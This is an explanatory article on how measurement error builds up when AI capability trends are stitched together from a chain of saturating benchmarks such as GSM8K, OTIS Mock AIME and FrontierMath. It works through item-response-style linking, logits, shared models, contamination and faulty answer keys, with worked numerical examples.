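# How error builds up when AI capability trends are stitched from a chain of benchmarks

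## Why long AI capability trends are stitched from many benchmarks

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Much of the public evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from benchmarks, but a single one rarely stays useful for more than a few years. A record running from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to the models of late 2026 therefore has to join scores from many benchmarks into one series. Each join adds some error, and a long record needs several.

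### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so near its ceiling that their scores no longer separate them. FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in fourteen months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, released it in July 2025 as a set of 50 mathematics problems. Most of the problems came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent some weeks turning research into a question with a checkable answer. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), the best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch AI's page of sample problems suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

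Scores then climbed quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 19%. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

In June 2026 Epoch AI revised the test after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and 7 removals in Tier 4, which left 43 problems. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on this new set within weeks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, equivalent to missing one of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had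 solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The 38% and the 88% come from different sets of problems, so some of the rise between them may come from the repairs, because a faulty answer key lowers every model's score by marking correct answers wrong.

Scores start again near zero on the next test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked models to prove or disprove 68 unsolved conjectures in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Astra, which was nearly perfect on Tier 4, scored 3%.

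Other mathematics tests have followed a similar pattern. GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, was released in October 2021, and GPT-4 scored 92% on it in March 2023. OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice papers for a selective American high-school contest, was released in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 91% on it eight months later. Epoch AI estimates that saturation usually takes one to three years.

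*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the first- and fifth-best scores on each of 60 language-model benchmarks with the noise expected from a test of that size. On 29 of them, the gap was small enough to earn a rating of high or very high saturation. This count is only a rough guide to how many benchmarks are near their ceiling, because the rating also includes benchmarks where the top models cluster at a low score and progress has stalled. The ratings were also sensitive to the researchers' assumption about how noise shrinks with test size. When they changed it, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks kept the same rating, although the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same. Larger tests tended to be less saturated in their data. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

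### Why one test cannot cover the whole period

A test that can distinguish between today's models is usually too hard for models from 2023, and a test that could distinguish between those older models is now too easy. Epoch AI's published scores up to September 2025 show this pattern across three mathematics tests of rising difficulty. A dash means the data include no score.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
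|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 91% | 7% | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | – | 45% | 5% |
| o3-mini, high setting (January 2025) | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5, high setting (August 2025) | – | 91% | 27% |

GPT-4 was near the maximum score on GSM8K but scored only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, where GPT-5 scored 91%. Because those two scores are near opposite ends of the scale, they show only that the gap between the models is large. By June 2026, models were also nearing the maximum score on the third test, with Claude Fable 5 at 87% on a corrected version.

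### The stitching model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way round this: put every model and every benchmark on one numerical scale. A model has a *capability*, which is its position on the scale. A benchmark has a *difficulty*, its position on the same scale, and a *slope*, which sets how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The model's expected score is then

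expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and it flattens towards 0% as capability falls below difficulty and towards 100% as it rises above. The formula assumes that one number can describe how capable a model is. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly true but defend it as the simplest starting point.

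Epoch AI regularly updates a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single measure of general capability. It uses models tested on more than one benchmark to estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others.

In its notes on method, Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.966, so the model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)), or about 72%.

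Stitching mostly runs the other way, from a score to a capability, and for that the useful quantity is the *logit*, the logarithm of the odds of success: ln(p/(1−p)). A score of 50% has a logit of 0, a score of 88% a logit of about 2, and a score of 12% a logit of about −2. The logit undoes σ, so the curve becomes a straight line:

logit of expected score = slope × (capability − difficulty).

For the 72% above, the odds are 0.72/0.28 = 2.57 and the logit is 0.94. Dividing by the slope gives 4.5 points, which puts the model at 149.9, a tenth of a point too low because of rounding.

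### Why very high and very low scores carry little information

Solving one more problem changes a score's logit much more when the score is near 0% or 100% than when it is near 50%. On a benchmark of 41 problems, the size of the private Tier 4 set, going from 20 correct answers to 21 raises the logit by about 0.1, while going from 39 to 40 raises it by 0.72. At ARC-AGI's slope, the first change corresponds to half an ECI point and the second to more than three. A perfect score would have an infinite logit, so Epoch AI trims all scores to between 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting the model.

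Near a benchmark's ceiling, one lucky answer or one faulty problem can move a model a long way on the scale. The same is true near the floor, where some scores reflect the test's format more than the model's ability. Ho and colleagues note that pure guessing earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%.

There is no sharp cutoff where a score stops being useful, but 10% and 90% are reasonable limits. At either limit, one extra point of capability raises the expected score only about a third as much as it does at 50%. Epoch AI uses the same range and includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores fall within it.

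With a slope of 0.21, ARC-AGI gives scores between 10% and 90% over a range of about 21 ECI points. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Covering that 48-point gap would take three tests as steep as ARC-AGI if their ranges did not overlap, and more if they did.

A single benchmark with a shallow enough slope could in principle cover a long trend. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI and a slope of 0.08, which stretches its useful band to about 55 points. The shallow slope also lowers its resolution, because even in the middle of the range a model has to gain five points of capability to raise its score by ten percentage points. WeirdML dates only from January 2025, so extending the trend further back would require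 running older models on it, and it would still measure only one kind of task.

### Links and chains

Benchmarks with different useful bands can still go on one scale if some models have taken both. Call these *shared models*. Suppose a model has scores on test 1 and test 2. Its capability is the same number in both equations, so it cancels out, and what remains is a relation between the two scores:

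logit on test 2 = (slope 2 / slope 1) × (logit on test 1) + slope 2 × (difficulty 1 − difficulty 2).

This is a straight line, and an estimate of it is called a *link*. A link has two unknowns, its slope and its height, so estimating it takes at least two shared models of different capability. Scores scatter around the line, and a link based on few models, or on models near the floor or ceiling, can be quite inaccurate.

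A *chain* is a sequence of links that joins an old benchmark to a current one through intermediate tests. The three mathematics tests in the table form a short chain from GSM8K through OTIS Mock AIME to FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. In Epoch AI's data, five models took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and all five scored 7% or less on OTIS Mock AIME. More than forty took both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, but only nine of them reached 10% on FrontierMath. No model took both GSM8K and FrontierMath. If these were the only tests available, any estimate of how much harder FrontierMath is than GSM8K would have to go through OTIS Mock AIME and would include the errors of both links.

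The ECI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together rather than linking benchmarks one at a time, and its other benchmarks provide other ways to connect the same two tests. But it can relate benchmarks only through the models they share, so when an old and a new test have no models in common, comparing them still depends on the benchmarks in between.

### Origin, unit and anchors

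Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's *origin* (where zero lies) or its *unit* (how large one point is), however many links the chain has. In the worked example, the expected score depends only on 0.21 × (150 − 145.4). Adding 1,000 to both the capability and the difficulty leaves the difference at 4.6. Dividing both by ten and multiplying the slope by ten leaves the product at 0.966. Every predicted score stays the same, so no amount of benchmark data can distinguish between these versions of the scale.

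Researchers therefore have to choose the scale's origin and unit. They do this by fixing the values of one or more models or benchmarks, called *anchors*. Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, and gave it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-4 near 126. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about one unit on the first scale and 24 points on the second. Neither figure is more correct, just as Celsius is no more correct than Fahrenheit.

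The choice is harmless in itself, but it fixes the scale only at the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025). For models released well before or after them, both the position on the scale and the size of a point depend on the links connecting those models to the anchors.

Schools and examination boards faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Testing professionals call putting scores from different test forms on one scale *equating*, and the stitching model descends from that work. Its formula comes from item response theory, which models the chance of a right answer from a student's ability and a question's difficulty, letting examiners compare students who sat different papers. The classical theory uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues fit the formula to a benchmark's average score because question-level results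 are not available for many benchmarks.

A stitched trend from GPT-4 to the present therefore depends on a chain of links, each estimated from a limited set of shared models and each somewhat wrong. How fast does the error grow as the chain gets longer, and at what length does it exceed the trend being measured?

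## The error in one link between two benchmarks

How fast the error grows along a chain depends on how large it is in a single link. The simplest case has two benchmarks with the same slope, set to 1, so that one unit of capability is worth one logit on either test. The relation between a shared model's two scores then reduces to

logit on old test − logit on new test = difficulty of new test − difficulty of old test.

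We therefore get a separate estimate of how much harder the newer test is from each shared model, and the link is the average of these estimates. Suppose one model gets 75% on the old test and 30% on the new one. Its logits are 1.10 and −0.85, a difference of 1.95. For a second model, with scores of 85% and 50%, the difference is 1.73, and for a third, with 93% and 60%, it is 2.18. The average is 1.95, so the newer test is about two logits harder.

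If the stitching model were exactly right and the scores had no error, all three differences would be the same. In practice they differ, which leaves some error in their average. Testing professionals call this method common-person linking. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used it to join subsets of questions through models that had answered all of them, with at least 3,467 models in each calibration. Links between separate benchmarks can average over far fewer models, such as the five that join GSM8K to OTIS Mock AIME.

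### Too few questions

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers could have asked. If a model would answer a fraction p of all such questions correctly, its score on N of them has a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of √(p(1−p)/N). Near p, a small change in the score changes the logit by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

standard error of a logit score = 1/√(N·p(1−p)).

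With 200 questions, the standard error in logits is 0.14 for a score of 50% and 0.32 for a score of 95%. The error is larger at 95% because a small change in a score near 100% changes its logit a lot. Four times as many questions would halve both errors.

The formula works well only for fairly long tests with independent questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against error bars of this type, usually justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula's 0.31 for the 41 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, at a score of 50%, is therefore only a rough guide. Questions can also come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. When *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) allowed for such groups on two popular tests, some standard errors more than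 tripled. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as dividing the number of independent questions by nine, so a test with 200 grouped questions could have as large an error as one with about 22 independent questions.

### Models that suit one test better than another

The stitching model gives each AI model a single capability level, but real models are better at some things than others. Ho and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than their fit predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar pattern across many benchmarks. After general capability, the next largest component in the scores was a tendency to do well on agentic tasks (long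 jobs that a model carries out step by step) and poorly on vision and mathematics, though this component was only borderline significant.

A link between two benchmarks is biased when the models they share tend to be stronger on one of them. If most of the models linking a mathematics test to SWE-bench Verified are Claude models, the coding test will look easier than it is. Adding shared models with different strengths would help, but adding coding problems wouldn't, because Claude models would do well on those too.

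The same thing happens on a smaller scale within a single benchmark. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions that favour some model families, such as Llama or Qwen, over others of equal ability. They then rescored the models on the half of each benchmark where this effect was weakest, keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty the same. They counted how often two models from different families swapped places if their original scores were within one percentage point of each other. In four of the five benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of these pairs swapped, compared with only 11% to 25% when the models were rescored on random halves of the same length. The favouritism appeared again in a separate group of models, so it wasn't just luck. But it was small, since the overall rankings hardly changed, and no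 family came out ahead on every benchmark.

Benchmarks that test similar skills should make better links, though perhaps not much better. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

### Prompts, scaffolds and contamination

A score also depends on the prompt and the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools and limits how many steps it can take. Ho and colleagues note that, in the scores they collected from outside sources, the scaffold generally isn't the same for every model on a benchmark. When a model had several scores from different setups, they kept the highest, which favours models that people have tested more often.

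Adding questions can't remove the error that comes from a model's test setup, because the same setup affects every question. Adding shared models can average it out if the setups differ haphazardly from model to model. If everyone runs the newer test with better tools than the older one, every shared model scores higher on the newer test and the error stays in the average.

The same problem arises when many scores come from one source. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 quantitative results used as evidence of AI progress and found that 52 came from a single measurement programme run by METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Costa points out that results based on the same tasks and the same choices in fitting the data can share errors, so the 52 results are not independent checks.

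*Contamination* occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out. Older tests are more exposed because their questions have been public for longer. If some of the shared models had trained on GSM8K's questions, their scores on it would be too high, and OTIS Mock AIME would look harder by comparison than it is. Adding shared models averages out differences in how contaminated they are, but the average would still be biased because contamination almost never lowers a score.

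Ho and colleagues tested for a related effect. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks on which a major AI developer had published a score and from benchmarks on which none had. Estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher, which is between two and three months of progress at the frontier's average pace of 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap at least as large. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because each set had only about ten benchmarks and a published score is an unreliable sign that a developer has trained for a benchmark.

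### Why related models count for less

Averaging over n shared models reduces their error by a factor of √n only if the errors are independent. Models from the same developer often share training data, methods and sometimes a base model, so a test that suits one of them probably suits the others. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then n models are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

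independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, three models from one developer are worth 1.5. Six models, three from each of two unrelated developers, are then worth only three.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but there is good evidence that related models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had been guessing. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On a second set of 71 models, the company effect was only about 2 points.

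More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Newer benchmarks get most of their useful scores from the strongest models, so even a varied group of shared models may be less independent than it looks. But these figures measure agreement on individual answers and can't be converted directly into a value of ρ for a link.

### Random and systematic error

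For a chain, the most important distinction is between *random* link error, which changes direction from one link to the next, and *systematic* link error, which goes in the same direction each time.

The specialised strengths of Claude models are a source of random error. A link that relies on Claude models makes the newer test look too easy if that test is SWE-bench Verified and too hard if it is GeoBench. Within each link, the error is the same for all Claude models, so adding more of them doesn't reduce it, but over many links to different tests the errors would partly cancel.

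Faulty answer keys can produce systematic error. Suppose 5% of the answer keys on both tests are wrong, so that correct answers to those questions earn nothing. A model that would score 95% on the old test with a correct key gets just over 90%, and its logit falls from 2.94 to 2.23. On the new test its score falls from 50% to 47.5%, which lowers its logit by only 0.10. The measured difference between the tests is then 2.33 logits instead of 2.94, so the new test looks 0.6 logits easier than it is. Shared models usually score high on the old test and low on the new one, so the same error would recur at link after link.

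Contamination of older tests causes error in the opposite direction. Ho and colleagues suspect an error in that direction in their own results too, because they think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks when few models score well on them. Errors in opposite directions may partly offset each other, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

School exams show how differently the two kinds of error respond to more data. In *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, Benton and Carroll (2025) split each of 1,000 real exams into two versions with some questions in common. These questions link the versions as shared models link two AI benchmarks. For each version, the researchers used results from a different group of candidates, then estimated which scores on the two versions were equivalent. Every exam had at least 5,000 candidates, so they could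 compare each estimate with a reliable answer.

With one standard method, two test versions that had 18% of their content in common, and groups chosen at random, the median error fell from 3.5% of the marks with 50 candidates per version to 0.5% with 2,000. This is close to the expected fall in random error, because 40 times as many candidates should divide it by √40, or about 6.3, which gives 0.55%. When one group was much stronger than the other, the error only fell from 8.1% to 6.5%. The method didn't fully correct for the difference between the groups, and adding candidates doesn't reduce the error this causes.

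With the same unequal groups, 2,000 candidates and 25% of each version in common, the best methods based on item response theory had a median error of about 1.1%.

### A running example

The following sections use one example, with invented but realistic numbers, to work out how link errors build up. Five links join six benchmarks in a chain, each benchmark 2 logits harder than the one before. All six have a slope of 1. Each link has its own set of shared models, so an unusual model affects only one link. Every score has an independent random error of 0.5 logits, and there is no systematic error.

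The full chain covers 10 logits. If every test were as steep as ARC-AGI, those 10 logits would equal about 48 points on the ECI, the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

The error of 0.5 logits is close to the error in the stitching models. In Ho and colleagues' fit, actual scores typically differ from predicted ones by about 0.1 (10 percentage points), which is 0.4 logits for a score near 50%. Epoch AI starts from the same figure when it fits the ECI and assumes that the scatter narrows towards 0% and 100%, which would give a score of 80% an error of 0.08, or 0.5 logits.

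Only a small part of this error comes from having too few questions. On a 200-question test, the limited number of questions contributes 0.18 logits at a score of 80%. The squares of independent errors add, so unlimited questions would reduce the total from 0.50 to just 0.47 logits. Only better-matched tests, more consistent setups or more shared models can reduce the rest.

In the sparse case, each link has 6 shared models. In the dense case it has 30, and their capabilities are also more spread out. Each model's difference contains two errors of 0.5 logits, one from each test, which combine to √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5 × √2 = 0.71. Averaging over n models divides this by √n:

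link error = 0.5 × √2 / √n.

| | Sparse case | Dense case |
|---|---|---|
| Shared models per link | 6 | 30 |
| Spread of their true capability (standard deviation) | 1 logit | 1.5 logits |
| Error in one model's difference | 0.71 logits | 0.71 logits |
| Error in the link | 0.29 logits | 0.13 logits |

An error of 0.29 logits is about a seventh of the 2-logit step between two tests. It would make a model that should score 50% on the newer test look like one that should score 57% or 43%. The dense case has five times as many models, so its error is smaller by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

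Real links can have as few shared systems as the sparse case. Costa examined one link from the knowledge test MMLU to its harder successor MMLU-Pro, which had six shared systems, and one between two versions of METR's task-length measure, which had seven. He estimated that reliably detecting a 10% departure from equal slopes would take about 23 to 31 shared systems, which is close to the number in the dense case.

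The spread of the models' capabilities doesn't appear in the formula because this example assumes every slope is known. The spread matters once the slopes, and with them the unit of the scale, also have to be estimated.

The formula also assumes that the shared models are independent. If the six models in the sparse case came from two developers and gave only as much information as three independent models, the link error would be 0.41 logits instead of 0.29.

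## How link errors add up along a chain

The running example has five links between its easiest benchmark and its hardest. The estimated distance between those two benchmarks is the sum of the five estimated steps, so no model needs to take both tests. The error in that distance is the sum of the five link errors. Errors in the unit of the scale multiply along a chain, but for now we assume the unit is known exactly, so a link can be wrong only about how far apart its two tests are.

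### The square-root rule

Call the link errors e₁, e₂ and so on. After two links the total error is e₁ + e₂, and its square is

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂.

Let τ be the typical size of one link error, so that its square averages τ². If the errors are independent and average zero, the product e₁e₂ also averages zero, and the squared total averages 2τ². Each further link adds another τ² and some more products that average zero. After k links the squared error therefore averages kτ², and

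error after k links = τ√k.

A *random walk* is a sum of independent random steps. Someone who steps left or right on the toss of a coin is typically about 10 steps from the start after 100 tosses, because most of the steps cancel. Errors in school testing build up in the same way. Dorans and Haberman (2011), in *Sources of Score Scale Inconsistency*, point out that small random variations can add up to a substantial shift over time, even when examiners equate scores under good conditions. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, used a random walk to explain drift in SAT scores.

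In the sparse case τ is 0.29 logits, so the five-link chain has a typical error of 0.29 × √5 = 0.65 logits. In the dense case τ is 0.13 and the chain's error is 0.29. Five dense links together are as accurate as one sparse link because each dense link has five times as many shared models. The hardest benchmark is actually 10 logits above the easiest, and about two times out of three the sparse chain would put it between 9.35 and 10.65 logits above. If the six shared models in each sparse link came from two developers and were equivalent to only three independent ones, the chain's error would be 0.91 logits instead of 0.65.

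A single model's score in the example has a random error of 0.5 logits. Guo (2010), in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, warned that after many equatings the accumulated error may no longer be negligible compared with this kind of measurement error. In the example, the accumulated error equals the measurement error after three links in the sparse case and after 15 in the dense case.

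Simulated exams follow the square-root rule fairly closely. Battauz (2011), in *IRT Methods for Chain and Multiple Equating*, simulated four 30-question exams linked by a few common questions, and estimated the shift between the first exam's scale and each of the others along several paths. The typical error averaged 0.078 for the two direct links, 0.106 for the four two-link paths and 0.129 for the four three-link paths. Starting from 0.078, the rule gives 0.110 for two links and 0.135 for three. Individual paths departed further from the rule, partly because some links were less accurate than others. Between the first two exams, for example, the error was 0.071 for the direct link and 0.142 over three links, where the rule gives 0.123.

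Gafni and Melamed (1990), in *Using the Circular Equating Paradigm for Comparison of Linear Equating Models*, equated one version of Israel's university entrance test back to itself through chains of three or four links. Since each chain started and ended at the same test, any difference left at the end was error. The chains generally had larger errors than a single link, but the four-link chains weren't consistently worse than the three-link ones. Gafni and Melamed suggested that an extra link can cancel some of the earlier error. This result is only weak evidence against the square-root rule, which predicts just 15% more error on average for four links than for three. A difference that small is easy to miss in five chains, because the errors in any one chain may happen to nearly cancel.

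### Why random error doesn't swamp a steady trend

In the running example each link adds 2 logits to the true distance, so the distance grows in proportion to k while the random error grows only with √k. As a share of the distance, the error is

τ√k / 2k = τ / (2√k).

In the sparse case this is 14% after one link, 6.5% after five and 3.2% after twenty. Adding links makes the last benchmark's position less accurate but the average step more accurate. If capability keeps rising at a steady rate, random error in the level of the scale always stays smaller than the total rise.

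The argument depends on each link covering some distance. A link between two equally hard tests, such as a benchmark and a corrected version of it, adds τ² to the squared error without adding any distance. If each of the five steps in the example needed one such extra link, the chain would have ten links over the same 10 logits, and the sparse error would rise from 0.65 to 0.91.

FrontierMath Tier 4 has two versions, but the ECI doesn't link them directly. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, when a model has taken both versions of a FrontierMath test, the fit uses only its score on the corrected one. The two versions therefore share no models in the index and connect only through other benchmarks.

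### Adding a systematic error

Now suppose that every link also overstates the distance between its two tests by the same amount, β. These errors all have the same sign, so after k links they add up to kβ. The total error is then kβ plus the random part. When we square it, the product of the two parts again averages zero, which leaves

total error after k links = √(kτ² + k²β²).

With β = 0.1 logits, which is 5% of each 2-logit step, the errors in the running example are as follows.

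| Links | True distance | Random error, sparse | Random error, dense | Systematic error | Total error, sparse | Total error, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 40 | 1.29 | 0.58 | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.08 |

The systematic error, kβ, exceeds the random error, τ√k, when the number of links k is greater than τ²/β². This threshold is 8.3 links in the sparse case and 1.7 in the dense case. More shared models per link lower the threshold because they shrink only the random error. Over five links, going from 6 shared models per link to 30 cuts the random error by more than half, but the total error falls only from 0.82 to 0.58 logits. With unlimited shared models, it would still be 0.50.

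A systematic error of this size doesn't overwhelm the trend either, because it stays at 5% of the distance at any length. It makes the whole trend 5% too steep. Lengthening the record can't reduce the error in the average step below that 5%, whereas it could if all the errors were random.

Researchers can't detect this problem from the shared models alone. With 200 of them per link, the random error in each link would be only 0.05 logits, so the estimate of about 2.1 logits per step would look precise. To notice the extra 0.1, researchers would need another way to compare the same tests, such as a second path of links without the same fault.

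Real systematic errors vary from link to link. In the formula, β is their average, and the variation around that average belongs in τ.

In one case from Gafni and Melamed's study, errors with the same sign added up, though across subtests rather than links. The entrance test's total score combined five subtests. When the chain ended with a new group of candidates, the Tucker and Levine equating methods did about equally well on single subtests, with Levine having the smaller error in 13 of 25 comparisons. In one of those chains, Tucker's errors were negative on all five subtests, while Levine's were negative on three and partly cancelled. Tucker's error in the total score was much larger, which comparing the methods one subtest at a time wouldn't have shown.

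### When neighbouring links share models

The square-root rule assumes that link errors are independent. They are independent in the running example, because each link has its own shared models. In practice, some models take three or more tests in a chain and so belong to neighbouring links.

Suppose tests A, B and C are each 2 logits harder than the one before, and a model is expected to score 88%, 50% and 12% on them, or 2, 0 and −2 in logits. If it does unusually well on B and scores 62%, a logit of 0.5, the link from A to B gives a step of 1.5 logits, which is half a logit too small. If the same model also links B to C, that step is 2.5 logits, which is half a logit too large. The two steps add up to 4, the correct distance from A to C. The model's score on B cancels out because it is subtracted in the first link and added in the second, leaving only its scores on A and C. If a different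 model had linked B to C and scored exactly as expected, the sum would have been 3.5.

With more models, the size of the effect depends on how many of them the two links have in common. Let each link average over n models, with m models in both links, and let each score have a random error of s. Each of the m models contributes its error on B, divided by n, to both links with opposite signs. The average product of the two link errors, which statisticians call their *covariance*, is therefore

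covariance of neighbouring links = −m·s²/n².

The square-root rule took this product to average zero. A negative value means that the two errors tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel. Since τ² = 2s²/n, we can also write the covariance as −f·τ²/2, where f = m/n is the fraction of models in common. A chain of k links has k − 1 pairs of neighbours, and links further apart have no test in common, so

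error after k links = τ√(k − (k − 1)f).

With f = 0, this is the square-root rule. With f = 1, when the same models take every test, the error is τ however long the chain is, and the chain is as accurate as a direct comparison of its first and last tests. For the five sparse links, the error would fall from 0.65 logits to 0.50 if neighbouring links shared half their models, and to 0.29 if they shared all of them.

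Long chains can't get close to f = 1, because no model gives informative scores on both very easy and very hard tests. With a slope of 1, scores between 10% and 90% cover about 4.4 logits of capability. A model scores in that range on three tests spaced 2 logits apart only if its capability is within 0.2 logits of the middle test's difficulty. If the shared models were spread evenly over the range where two neighbouring tests are both informative, only about a sixth of them would also be informative on the next test. The five-link error would then be 0.60, only slightly below 0.65.

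The square-root rule can overstate a chain's random error when the links are short, so spacing the tests more closely helps more than the rule suggests. Tests 1 logit apart would need ten links to cover the same 10 logits, and with six models per link the rule gives an error of 0.91. The actual error would be 0.55, because about 70% of the models in each link would also be informative on the next test.

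Real score tables have less overlap than this. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which rebuilt the ECI with several separate skills, had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker. No frontier model had scores on the eight older question-answering tests that best defined one of its skills, and the newest models with scores on them dated from mid-2024 or earlier.

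### What makes errors lean one way

Systematic errors can cancel at a middle test in the same way as random ones. Call the models that link a test to its easier neighbour the earlier group, and those that link it to its harder neighbour the later group. A group's *deviation* on a test is how many logits higher it scores than its capability predicts. Adding up the links then gives

error from a middle test = later group's deviation − earlier group's deviation.

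Each test in the middle of a chain is linked to the previous test by one group of models and to the next test by another, and anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. If Claude models link SWE-bench Verified to the tests on both sides, their strength at coding adds no error, but if Gemini models are used for the later link, the difference between the two families on SWE-bench Verified stays in the chain. Systematic error accumulates when the later group differs from the earlier one in the same direction at test after test.

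Contamination of ageing tests does this. When a benchmark joins the chain, it is new, and the models tested on it were trained before its questions were published. A year or two later it serves as the easier test in the next link, for models that may have seen the questions in training, which would inflate their scores. Raising a score by just one percentage point, from 88% to 89%, adds about 0.1 logits to the link, the value of β in the table. If that happened in all five links, the chain would show 10.5 logits of progress instead of 10, an overstatement of 5%.

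AI data provide some evidence of this. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a capability scale in which ten benchmarks link models from before and after July 2024. Zhu checked whether models with the same estimated capability scored differently on any of the ten depending on their release year. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test this way showed such a difference, even after Zhu allowed for the ceiling. Zhu considers this consistent with contamination but notes that models from different years differ in other ways too. A more direct test would compare models released before and after a benchmark's questions came out. Zhu couldn't run this test on seven of the ten benchmarks because they were older than nearly all the models in the data.

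Developers can also push scores up by training towards popular benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make the ECI overestimate some models, and mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do it more aggressively. If developers start training towards a benchmark only after it becomes popular, the later group benefits more, and the link error has the same sign as the error from contamination. If they do it from the start and to the same extent, the two groups' deviations cancel.

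Selective reporting may add to the error at the old end of a chain. Developers reported 40% of the scores on Zhu's ten linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others. Epoch AI also relies on developers' reports for 14 benchmarks, most of them older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU. It tries to limit the problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but those cover mainly newer benchmarks.

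Compression near the ceiling has the opposite effect, because faulty answer keys lower high scores the most, and the later group has the high scores. In the running example, if 5% of the answer keys on every test were wrong, and each link's models should score 88% on the easier test and 50% on the harder one, the measured step would be 1.73 logits instead of 2, so β would be −0.27. Over five links, the chain would measure 8.7 logits instead of 10. With a 2% error rate, β would be −0.12.

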